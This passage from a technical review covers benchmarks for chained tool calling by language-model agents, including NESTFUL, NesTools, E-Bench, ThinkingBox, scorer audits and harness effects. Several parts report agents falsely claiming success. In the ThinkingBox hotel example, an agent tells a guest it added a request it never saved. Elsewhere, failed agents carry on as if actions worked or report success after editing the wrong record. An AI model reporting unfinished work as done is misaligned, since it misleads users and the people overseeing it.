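Other effects make chains less accurate than the formula predicts. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Llama-3.1-8B got 70.0% of calls right in one-call tasks but 54.3% in eight-call tasks, even when its history contained no errors. A value of $p$ measured on single calls would be too high for that model's chains.

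In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) compared the formula with results from 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers work at Postman, which makes software for working with web services. They generated 13 simulated services, most with a series of 20 subtasks. In one subtask, a nightly job fails because its access token has expired, and the model has to renew the token and fetch the latest reading. Models attempted the subtasks separately and in chains of up to 20.

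The models passed 92.9% of subtasks tested separately and 74.4% of runs on nine chains of 20 subtasks each. The 74.4% excludes two chains that no model ever passed, where the grader checked steps the instructions did not mention. Including them lowers the pass rate to 60.9%. Multiplying the success rates for the separate subtasks gives a predicted pass rate of 41.4% on the nine chains, well below the actual rate. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual rates were both about 84%.

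Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Wan and colleagues graded only the last subtask and the earlier steps it depended on, and they deliberately kept such dependencies sparse. The median successful run made 14 calls for 20 subtasks, so models evidently skipped some of the work. Setting $n = 20$ therefore overstates how many steps had to succeed.

The failures were also concentrated in particular tasks. Of the 219 failed runs on the nine chains, 169 left the service in the correct final state but reported the answer incorrectly, and 167 of those came from two chains. Failures were similarly concentrated across the whole benchmark, where the share of tasks that a frontier model passed on all five attempts was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below its average pass rate. If a model had an 88% chance of passing each task and its failures were independent, it would pass all five attempts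 on only 53% of tasks.

### NESTFUL

Basu and colleagues designed NESTFUL, the source of the poster problem, to test nested calls. It has 1,861 tasks, and every tool in them can be run. Of these tasks, 1,415 are mathematical word problems that use 40 tools, such as `divide` and `volume_cylinder`, and take an average of 5.1 calls. The other 446 are coding tasks, written by a language model, that draw on about 880 Python functions and take an average of 2.1 calls. In both groups, the researchers kept only tasks whose reference sequence produced the expected answer when run.

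In the main test, the model writes the whole sequence in advance, using labels as in the poster problem. The prompt contains one or three worked examples and a short list of tools that always includes the necessary ones. Basu and colleagues use several measures:

- F1 scores for tool names and parameter names. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's names that are correct, with recall, the share of the required names that it gives.
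- Partial-sequence accuracy, based on how many of the model's calls match the reference calls, including their arguments.
- Full-sequence accuracy, the share of tasks in which the entire sequence matches the reference.
- Win rate, the share of tasks in which all the predicted calls run and produce the correct final answer.

The table shows results with three worked examples, as percentages.

| Model | Tool names (F1) | Parameter names (F1) | Partial sequence | Full sequence | Win rate |
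|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 41 | 38 | 28 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 | 42 | 37 | 29 | 60 |
| Hammer2.0-7b | 61 | 30 | 29 | 22 | 25 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 65 | 29 | 28 | 21 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 41 | 18 | 13 | 7 | 14 |
| xLAM-2-8b | 47 | 17 | 15 | 4 | 4 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the version of GPT-4o tested dates from August 2024. They still show that a model's score on one benchmark can be a poor guide to its score on another. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, xLAM-2-8b had some of the highest pass rates on BFCL, but here it succeeds on 4% of tasks.

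The best models had win rates of around 75% on tasks with a single dependency, but the rate fell sharply on tasks with two or more. Models did fairly well when one call fed the next, but much worse when a call needed the results of two others. To find the difference between the squares of 4 and 3, for example, a model has to call `square` twice, give each result its own label, and pass both to the subtraction tool in the right order.

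Depth may not explain the whole drop. The coding tasks average only 2.1 calls, so most tasks with one dependency are probably coding tasks, while the deeper ones are mostly word problems. A model can fail a word problem because it doesn't know how to solve it, even if it can pass values between calls correctly.

Basu and colleagues also compared planning the whole sequence with ReAct. The table shows win rates as percentages.

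| Model | Whole plan, one example | Whole plan, three examples | ReAct, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 60 | 46 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Hammer2.0-7b | 16 | 25 | 7 |

Comparing ReAct with the one-example results favours ReAct for the two larger models. With three examples, DeepSeek-V3 does better when it plans everything in advance than with ReAct. A fourth model, AgentLM-13B, succeeded at no tasks with either ReAct or a one-example plan, although its developers had trained it for agent tasks. The comparison doesn't settle which method handles deep chains better, because the result depends on the model and on how many examples of the label format it has seen.

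### NesTools

Han and colleagues tested 22 models on the 1,000 tasks of NesTools, the source of the wine example. The tasks take an average of 3.04 calls. For each necessary tool, the prompt also included five similar ones as distractions. The researchers gave each model separate F1 scores for choosing the tools, ordering them, filling in arguments, and filling in the nested arguments that come from earlier calls. They also measured the share of tasks in which the model got all of these right.

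| Model | Tool choice | Order | Arguments | Nested arguments | Whole chain right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 87.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 75.7 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 73.6 | 77.0 | 71.3 | 25.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.2 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 66.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 78.8 | 63.6 | 68.4 | 58.3 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 41.7 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 59.1 | 35.2 | 42.1 | 19.1 | 4.6 |

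Llama-3.1-405B has the highest average of the four F1 scores but completes far fewer chains than GPT-4o. The Llama models often wrote a correct value in the wrong data type, and one such mistake fails the whole chain. Among the small models, Qwen2-7B most often failed to recognise that an argument should come from an earlier call. Llama-3.1-8B was better at recognising this but often chose the wrong result.

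Later models can also be much better at choosing tools than at filling in their arguments. *UniToolBench* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks built from 197 tools. DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 score of 71.4 for choosing tools but only 21.2 for arguments. GPT-4.1 chose tools about as well, with a score of 72.0, and scored 72.9 for arguments.

In NesTools, models chose tools less accurately as nesting depth increased. Han and colleagues' depth chart covers only tool choice, so it doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls for the values passed to tools. The hardest structure they compared was a three-call chain in which the last call also needs the first call's result, as in the wine task. This agrees with NESTFUL's finding that joining two results is difficult.

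Linking words in the requests, such as "then" and "after that", helped somewhat with the order. When Han and colleagues removed them, Llama-3.1-8B's order score fell from 47.3 to 41.0. A user who doesn't describe the steps in sequence would probably see worse results.

The two benchmarks also count depth differently. NesTools counts the calls along the longest chain, while NESTFUL counts the dependencies between them. The wine task therefore has depth 3 by NesTools' count and depth 2 by NESTFUL's. A task at depth 1 has no nesting in NesTools, but in NESTFUL it already passes one call's result to another. The sharp drop at depth 2 in NESTFUL is therefore at depth 3 by NesTools' count.

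### What the scores leave out

Exact-match scoring counts valid alternatives as wrong. In the poster problem, dividing the area by π and then by 2 gives the same radius as dividing by 2 and then by π, but only one order matches the reference. GPT-4o's win rate on NESTFUL was 32 percentage points above its full-sequence accuracy, so in about a third of the tasks it reached the right answer by a different sequence. NesTools has no win rate because its tools can't be run.

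*ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du et al., 2025) uses a more flexible form of matching. Its 1,000 travel-booking tasks use 43 functions from Booking.com and average 5.07 calls each. A call counts as correct if it is identical to the reference, returns the same response, or has the same meaning according to GPT-4o, as with "NY" and "New York". Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 61.0% of the tasks, GPT-4o 60.5% and Qwen2.5-72B 40.1%. But the reference is still a single sequence of calls, the shortest the annotators found. The benchmark also excludes search results that would have left several reasonable choices, so it doesn't test what a model does with two equally suitable hotels.

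A win rate can overstate how well a model uses tools, because the model may reach the right answer without them. Basu and colleagues found that the best models sometimes did a tool's work themselves when using ReAct, as models did with the circle's circumference in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*. A model can do this when the tool calculates something like the area of a square poster, but not when it looks up an order number in a private database.

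*ToolHop* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without tools on 995 questions that each take three to seven tools. One question asks for the day of the week on which the inventor of a certain oil engine was born, which requires finding the inventor's name and then the date of birth. GPT-4o answered 49.0% of the questions correctly when required to use tools and 23.1% without any. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 38.1% correctly with tools and 36.1% without, so its score with tools is weak evidence that it can chain them.

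An unfamiliar format can also lower the scores. As far as Basu and colleagues know, none of the open models they tested had learned NESTFUL's label format in training. Increasing the worked examples from one to three raised DeepSeek-V3's full-sequence accuracy from 9% to 29% on the same tasks. The models in *Small agents should know what their tools do* had learned a similar notation, but only for identifiers and addresses. On NESTFUL they rarely used it to pass on a computed value, and the version trained on the raw data matched the full sequence in 0.1% of tasks.

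### Changing depth while keeping the number of calls fixed

In most benchmarks, deeper tasks also take more calls, which makes it hard to separate the effect of depth from the effect of the number of calls. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with FuncBenchGen, a program that generates dependency graphs of a chosen size and depth. It turns each node into a function with a meaningless name, such as `func_yep`. The model receives some starting values and has to find a target value. It can tell which functions connect only by comparing their input and output types. A function given a wrong input returns a random wrong number instead of an error.

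The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over different depths and numbers of irrelevant functions.

| Model | 5 required calls | 10 required calls | 20 required calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5 | 14.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

Under the compounding formula, doubling the number of calls should square the success rate. GPT-5's 72.5% at five calls would become 52.6% at ten, but the actual figure was 38.2%. Squaring 38.2% gives 14.6% at twenty calls, close to the measured 15.0%. The models in APIFlow-Bench, by contrast, did much better than the formula. One likely reason for the difference is that every required function in FuncBenchGen contributes to the target, so a model can't skip any.

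When Maekawa and colleagues kept the number of required calls at ten, GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time at depth 1, where nine calls each feed directly into the last one, but less than 30% of the time at depths 4 to 8. This drop is the clearest evidence that depth itself makes a task harder. However, GPT-5 did slightly better at depths 8 and 9, where the graph is almost or entirely a single line, than at depths 5 to 7, where several branches have to meet. A long line is easier to follow because each result feeds into only one later call.

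GPT-5 made 79.6% of its faulty calls too early, using a value it had not yet obtained. In the rest, the correct value was already available, but it used an incorrect one. Maekawa and colleagues then had every function return a list of all the values found so far along with its own result. The list contained no new information, but GPT-5's success rate on five-call tasks rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse.

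These scores are probably lower than they would be with ordinary tools, because an ordinary name such as `get_product_origin` suggests what to do with the result. Maekawa and colleagues also stopped each run after twice the minimum number of calls, which limited how much a model could recover by retrying. Accuracy also depended on the amount of reasoning. At its minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 solved fewer than 20% of five-call tasks whenever the list contained irrelevant functions.

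### Longer tasks and newer models

Several benchmarks from 2026 also report lower accuracy on longer tasks, though they control depth less closely. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) reports that 24 models using live MCP services solved, in pooled results, 39% of tasks that needed one or two tools, 23% of those that needed three or four, and 13% of those that needed five or more. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tests models with faulty tools, the accuracy of Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite fell from 57.7% on simpler tasks to 46.2% on more complex ones. Accuracy did not fall steadily for every model in that test, which suggests that the type of fault and the structure of the task matter as well as the number of tools.

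*ToolMATH* (2026) plots accuracy against the number of calls a model actually made. This is harder to interpret because the model partly determines the length of its chain. GPT-5 often avoided long chains by solving the problem directly. A model that is struggling may also make extra calls, so long chains can result from failure as well as cause it.

Many of the benchmarks designed for dependent calls have published results only for older models. The NesTools, ToolHop and ComplexFuncBench papers test models from 2024 or earlier. *ToolComp* (2025) has 485 tasks with human-checked answers, and about 85% of the tasks take at least three tool calls. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest in the paper, with 61.8%. Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Chat)* leaderboard covers the 198 ToolComp tasks that use only web search and Python. Its newest entries are from early 2025, and Scale AI now lists it as a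 legacy leaderboard. OpenAI's o3-mini has the highest score, 63.5%, but the margins of error are so wide that 19 models share first place, including one with 51.3%.

NESTFUL is still used, but mostly to test small models and new methods. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) describes a harness called HEART and compares it with the original GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 results. *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026) runs HEART with Qwen3-8B. Popescu and colleagues used NESTFUL to test looped models, which pass text through the same layers several times. Yu and colleagues tested a more recent frontier model, Claude Opus 4.7, but only on single calls taken from NESTFUL's chains, so their results can't replace a win rate for the whole chain.

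APIFlow-Bench has more recent results, from July 2026, for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4 and others, but not for any Google model. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on 20-subtask chains. It passed 72.7% of its runs across all 11 chains and 88.9% across the nine that at least one model could pass. Because there are so few chains, the 90% interval around the 72.7% is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, and overlaps with every other model's. The results show that current models can often complete long tasks with some dependencies, but not which model is best at this or how any of them would handle 20 calls that all depend on one another.

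## How reliably do models complete multi-step tasks in realistic systems?

In most of the failed runs on APIFlow-Bench's longest chains, the model left the service in the correct state but reported the answer incorrectly. Reporting success when the service is in the wrong state can do more harm. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a hotel guest asks a support agent for a quiet room, away from the lifts. The agent asks for the booking reference, checks the reservation and tells the guest that it has added the request. But the booking's list of special requests is still empty, and the guest finds out on arrival.

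A benchmark can catch this by giving the model tools to operate a simulated service with its own database. A scorer then compares the final database with the correct one.

### Ways of grading a task

*Small agents should know what their tools do* explains that BFCL grades single requests by comparing each call with a reference call. On longer tasks, this method would mark valid alternatives as wrong, as exact matching does on NESTFUL. In the quiet-room task, an agent might read the support ticket first or repeat a lookup after a temporary fault and still update the booking correctly.

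A second language model can act as judge instead. It can accept different wordings and assess things that a database doesn't record, such as whether the agent warned the guest that the hotel cannot guarantee a quiet room. But the judge may pass a failed run because the agent reported success, and it may grade the same run differently a second time.

Comparing databases avoids both problems, because neither the order of the calls nor the agent's own account affects the final records. It takes more preparation, though. Every attempt has to start from an identical copy of the database, and the tools must be the only way to change it. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the research paper on ThinkingBox, define the verdict on a task $x$ as

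$$V(x, \rho) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i(s_T, e, \rho),$$

where $s_T$ is the final state, $e$ is the set of changes the agent made and $\rho$ is the record of the run. Each check $c_i$ returns 1 or 0, so a single failed check fails the task. The checks look for unwanted changes as well as missing ones, such as a duplicate support ticket or an edit to another guest's booking.

ToolSandbox, an earlier benchmark with a simulated user, also evaluates intermediate steps. According to *SO-Arena* (2026), it defines milestones, which must occur in order, and minefields, which must not occur. For a request to text a friend, a milestone might be finding the friend's number, and a minefield might be texting someone else. The score measures how closely the run matches the milestones and drops to zero if the agent hits a minefield. Partial credit shows how far a model got, but an unfinished task can score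 better than the user would rate it.

### E-Bench

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of three Tencent products: the online game *Honor of Kings*, QQ Music and Tencent Meeting. Each simulation is a database of 12 to 16 linked tables, which the model can reach only through 25 to 33 tools. In one task, the model had to choose the participants for a meeting, search their schedules, reserve a room, create the meeting, update the calendars and set up a group chat.

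Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the tasks. It could query the whole database directly and run code, whereas the models under test could do neither. Zheng and colleagues describe this difference as two gaps. The information gap is that a request gives a rule for finding values instead of the values themselves. For example, a user might refer to the unavailable songs among their favourites without listing them or saying how many there are. A model that reads only the first page of favourites will miss some. The tool gap is that the model needs many separate calls to do what the task writer did in a short program, such as paging through results, counting them and comparing two lists.

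Software produced the answer key by recording how the database changed when the task writer carried out the task. Three models then attempted the task with the task writer's stronger tools, and the researchers kept the task only if at least two of them made matching changes. One of these models was GPT-5.5, which was later evaluated on the test, so the selection may have favoured it slightly. The researchers also removed tasks that a weak model solved easily, which lowers all models' scores.

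The correct solution changes 24.9 database rows on average, and as many as 221 in Tencent Meeting. An attempt passes only if every change matches, so inviting 30 of 31 people to a meeting counts as a failure.

Each model attempted every task three times. Avg@3 is the share of all attempts that succeeded, Pass@3 is the share of tasks with at least one success, and Pass^3 is the share of tasks where all three attempts succeeded. The last two columns come from E-Bench-Code, a version in which the model can also run code. All figures are percentages.

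| Model | Avg@3 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Avg@3 with code | Pass^3 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8 | 87.6 | 58.8 | 77.6 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0 | 83.0 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8 | 84.3 | 50.8 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.1 | 80.5 | 52.3 | 69.2 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 71.5 | 31.0 | 61.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 50.9 | 70.6 | 30.3 | 61.9 | 44.0 |
| Hy3 | 50.2 | 74.3 | 26.6 | 64.4 | 44.0 |
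| Seed 2.1 Pro | 47.9 | 65.3 | 28.8 | 53.0 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.6 | 64.7 | 22.0 | 62.5 | 40.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 41.1 | 62.8 | 20.1 | 46.9 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5 | 53.6 | 17.3 | 47.7 | 25.4 |

Without code, the average Avg@3 was 54.6%. *Honor of Kings* was the hardest product, with an average of 43.6%, compared with 58.9% for Tencent Meeting and 61.4% for QQ Music. Model rankings varied by product. Grok 4.5 ranked first on QQ Music but in the middle on *Honor of Kings*.

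Models that made more tool calls tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.57 across the 33 combinations of model and product. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model making few calls has often acted before it had all the information.

### Occasional and consistent success

Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.8% of attempts and solved 58.8% of tasks three times out of three. If every attempt at every task had an independent 73.8% chance of success, it would have solved only about 40% of tasks all three times ($0.738^3 \approx 0.40$). Readers can also use the published percentages to calculate how many tasks it solved once, twice or never.

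| Successes in three attempts | Tasks, Kimi-K3 | Tasks expected with an equal 73.8% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 190 | 130 |
| 2 | 52 | 138 |
| 1 | 41 | 49 |
| 0 | 40 | 6 |

Kimi-K3 therefore failed some tasks repeatedly and solved many others every time. The same holds for every model in the test, and failures clustered in a similar way on APIFlow-Bench. If $p_i$ is a model's chance of solving task $i$ and there are $N$ tasks, then on average

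$$\text{Pass}^3 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^3 \;\geq\; \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^3,$$

and the two sides are equal only if all the chances are the same.

This concentration makes retrying less useful than the average suggests. If every task had the same chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks, but Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on only 87.6%. In a live system, someone would also have to notice that the first attempt had failed and undo whatever it had changed.

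Three attempts are too few to show which tasks a model completes reliably. A model with an 80% chance of completing a task will still pass all three attempts about half the time, so with more attempts Kimi-K3 would probably fail at least once on some of the 190 tasks it passed consistently.

### Which tasks were hard, and what code changed

Zheng and colleagues labelled each task with the abilities it requires, and most tasks have more than one label. The table shows Avg@3 in percent, averaged over the 11 models.

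| The task requires the model to | Tasks | Without code | With code | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find items that meet several conditions | 72 | 51.9 | 62.6 | 10.6 |
| Calculate totals or rankings | 159 | 52.9 | 62.3 | 9.5 |
| Retrieve a complete set of records | 197 | 53.6 | 63.7 | 10.1 |
| Use earlier results in later steps | 207 | 54.1 | 62.8 | 8.7 |
| Judge an exact limit, such as a room's capacity | 144 | 57.4 | 64.9 | 7.6 |
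| Carry a change through to related records | 106 | 60.1 | 68.9 | 8.8 |

Using earlier results in later steps is the closest of these to nested calling. Models scored 54.1% on tasks that require it, almost the same as their overall average. Nearly two thirds of the tasks have this label, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of nesting, but the results give no sign that passing values forward is harder than collecting them all.

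In E-Bench-Code, the model can write Python programs that call the product's tools, as in programmatic tool calling. It still can't query the database directly, so it has to find the hidden facts itself. Every model improved, and the average rose from 54.6% to 63.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 12.3 points and moved from third place to first, while Gemini 3.5 Flash gained almost 20. The models issued 16 calls per task, down from about 60, but the tools didn't necessarily run less often, because one program can call a tool many times.

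The researchers conclude that code helps more with computation than with deciding what to do. The gains are consistent with this, but they differ by only three points between groups that share many tasks. Models also used code selectively. Results hardly changed on the tasks where a model never ran it, and these tasks were already easy.

The Pass@3 and Pass^3 figures for E-Bench-Code correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 284 for nine of the 11 models, whereas those for E-Bench correspond to whole numbers out of 323 for ten of the 11. The two versions may therefore not cover exactly the same tasks, which complicates the comparison.

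### ThinkingBox

ThinkingBox covers 507 tasks at five fictional businesses: a shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, an online bank and a consulting firm. A simulated user makes a request but gives some details only when the agent asks, and a written policy of up to 3,700 words determines what the agent may do. For example, when a bank employee requests access to an application, the agent has to check the person's role, existing access and approvals before granting it.

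Each model attempts every task 20 times. Here pass@1 is the average success rate, like Avg@3, and pass^20 is the share of tasks that a model completes in all 20 attempts. The results for Claude Opus 5, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B come from Li and colleagues, and the rest come from Microsoft's earlier leaderboard.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 25.3 |
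| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 10.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9 | 13.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7 | 3.2 |

The difference in pass@1 between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 is within the margin of error, but Claude Opus 5 succeeded on every attempt at 241 tasks, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 5's failures were therefore limited to 266 tasks, while GPT-5.4's were spread over 379.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 also have nearly the same average, but Kimi-K2.6 was much less consistent. It solved 84.2% of tasks at least once, compared with 70.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi-K2.6 could be the better choice if a person or program can check each result and retry failures from a clean copy. Claude Opus 4.6 would be safer for work that nobody checks, although it would also fail often.

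Averages also hide differences between businesses. Claude Opus 5 scored 80.7% in the shop but 50.0% on hotel bookings, where GPT-5.4 scored 68.1%. Across 14 models, the shop was easiest, at 58.8%, and the car insurer hardest, at 33.2%. Li and colleagues suggest the shop may be easier because models know standard shopping procedures better.

The researchers sorted failed runs by the evidence in their records. On average, 79.9% of failed runs contained a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent did not recover from. Some of these agents carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10.3%, the agent changed something but left the wrong result, for example by editing the wrong record, and sometimes still reported success. Unrecovered errors and lookups accounted for 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures. These categories describe what the records show and don't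 prove what caused a failure.

Many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes, so a harness that checks only for errors would miss these failures.

On 477 of the 507 tasks, the scorer checks the database but not the agent's final message, so an agent that makes the right change and then misinforms the user still passes. On the other 30, a judge model also answers a narrow question about the message, such as whether it says that a quiet room is subject to availability.

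The tasks are also simpler than real work. Each has only one correct final state, because the researchers excluded requests with several defensible outcomes. GPT-5.4-mini plays the simulated user, which is cooperative and never changes its request. A customer who misremembers a booking date would probably cause more failures.

### Other benchmarks and recent scores

τ-bench, from 2024, did much to establish this style of testing, with simulated customers, a written policy, a comparison of final databases and repeated attempts. Its results are now mostly historical. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which sets out an independent tester's methods, lists two of its successors, τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking, as legacy tests. The *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, run at Princeton, removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the worked examples in its prompt included tasks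 from the test. It has since stopped adding new models.

Scores on *The Tool Decathlon* have risen quickly. The benchmark has 108 tasks, which take about 20 turns on average, and a separate script checks the outcome of each task. *The Tool Decathlon* reported a best score of 38.6% in 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Agentpedia, a website that covers model releases, Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 61.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.9%. Fable 5 also averaged fewer turns, 19.8 compared with 24.5 for Opus 4.8.

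MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks that use 36 real MCP servers. A judge model checks whether each answer contains the expected claims. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* (2026) collects the scores that companies published up to June 2026.

| Model | Company that ran the test | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 83.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 82.2 |
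| Claude Opus 4.8 | Z.AI | 77.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | 77.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 appears twice, with scores 4.4 points apart, because each company uses its own harness. The top two models are only 0.3 points apart. CodingFleet therefore warns against comparing scores across companies.

A new model can also score much higher than its predecessor on one benchmark but no higher on another. On AutomationBench, which tests work across business software, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%, according to the vendor blog MindStudio. On ThinkingBox, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of AutomationBench with 657 tasks and gives no credit for a task if the agent does anything the rules forbid.

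### Do scorers agree with people?

All these figures depend on scorers that can be wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed the complete records of 496 tasks from four benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it grades | Tasks reviewed | Verdicts disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (retail) | final database and checks on the reply | 112 | 9.8% |
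| MCP-Atlas | judge model | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | calls and simulated state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | judge model | 95 | 30.5% |

Neither fixed rules nor a judge is consistently better for scoring. BFCL, which uses fixed rules, had more disputed verdicts than MCP-Atlas, which uses a judge. BFCL sometimes failed a run because of a difference in punctuation or in a field irrelevant to the request. Liu and Han separately found 31 faulty answer keys in BFCL's multi-turn tests.

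In one τ²-bench task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent made the correct changes and answered $708, the sum of $402 and $306. The scorer failed the agent because its reply did not contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. Vaghasiya and colleagues mistakenly list this flight task under retail.

A scorer can also pass an agent that has done nothing useful. In another task, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without returning anything. The agent passed because the answer key expected an unchanged database. The task's designers may have wanted no return, so this case is less clear-cut than the flight example.

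The 18.5% is the share of verdicts that were disputed, and the error in the overall score can be much smaller. On τ²-bench, the experts would have passed eight runs that the scorer failed and failed three that it passed. Correcting all 11 would raise the score by five tasks out of 112, or about 4.5 points. The audit used only one model per benchmark, and another model might trigger different scoring errors.

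Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench repeatedly to see how much its scores vary. In 23 complete runs with the same model and settings, the result ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. For each run, a language model writes new grading criteria for every task and then applies them. However, the agent's own behaviour also varies between runs. If each of the 95 tasks had an independent 69.4% chance of passing, the score would have a standard deviation of

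$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{95}} \approx 4.7 \text{ percentage points,}$$

close to the 5.4 that the researchers measured. The spread therefore shows that a single run can't separate models a few points apart, but it is weak evidence against the judge. To measure the judge's own variation, the researchers would have to grade the same set of runs repeatedly.

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which checks facts in the database first and consults a judge only on matters such as tone. It agreed with the experts on 95.5% of verdicts. Those verdicts came from different tasks and mostly different models, so the figure doesn't show that the method would have done better on the audited benchmarks. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports 89.5% agreement between people and its scorer on whether a task succeeded, about the same as the rate for τ²-bench. E-Bench is harder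 to check because its developers keep the tasks private so that nobody can train models on them.

### When software loses the calls

Errors before grading can also make a score wrong. The serving software has to recognise tool calls in the model's text. If it expects a different format from the one the model uses, it reports that the model made no call, without raising an error.

Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, showed that a model's setup can change its score. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an older open model, first with the general setup instructions for its model family and then with an adapter made for this particular model. The model's weights, the questions and the scorer stayed the same. The score rose from 0.00 to 0.96 on BFCL's simple Python tasks and from 0.00 to 0.19 on its multi-turn tasks.

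The adapter consists of a template, which sets out the tools in the prompt, and a parser, which finds the calls in the model's output. Wang and Sang tested each combination on 200 requests and counted how many calls the software recognised.

| Parser | General template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| General parser | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated parser | 0 | 196 |

Replacing only one part made no difference, so a developer who tried the two fixes separately could easily conclude that the model was at fault. But the model's original output already contained many correct calls. The researchers took its answers to 100 simple tasks, which had scored zero, and extracted the calls with another program. This time, 92 passed BFCL's official check.

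The mismatch would also have misrepresented larger models. On a set of programming problems, the share of outputs with an unrecognised call rose from 0% for the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model to 80% for the largest, while the software detected no calls from any of them. For Qwen3 models, whose format matched the software, the share never exceeded 2%. Errors this large are therefore mainly a risk when researchers run open models themselves with mismatched parts. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) makes a similar point about local tests and notes that existing benchmarks generally take this software for granted.

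Wang and Sang repeated the comparison on 115 τ-bench retail tasks. With the dedicated adapter, the number of calls that ran rose from 0 to 636, but solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, which could be chance. Most of the model's failures there were real. Without the adapter, the model solved seven tasks even though none of its calls ran, so an agent that can't use any tool can pass about 6% of this test. ThinkingBox's developers checked that their scorer rejects runs in which the agent does nothing.

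The surrounding software also affects frontier models' performance. Willison reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models learn unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the default harness and 99.9% in one made by OpenAI. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Its run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test chains of tool calls, but an agent working through a long chain also depends on what its harness keeps between requests.

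## Can training make models better at chaining tools?

A good harness can preserve an agent's reasoning and reject malformed calls, but the model still has to choose the next tool and pass it the right value. Developers usually train models to do this in two stages. The model first imitates correct chains of calls, then practises on tasks through reinforcement learning.

### Imitation, then practice

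In the imitation stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each call in a recorded chain from the request and the results so far. The recordings often come from a stronger model. Xu and colleagues note that this training teaches the basic syntax of tool use but limits the model to the behaviour in its examples. For instance, if the recorded chains contain no mistakes, the model gets no practice at recovering from them.

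For the second stage, many researchers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. In its usual form, the method then computes

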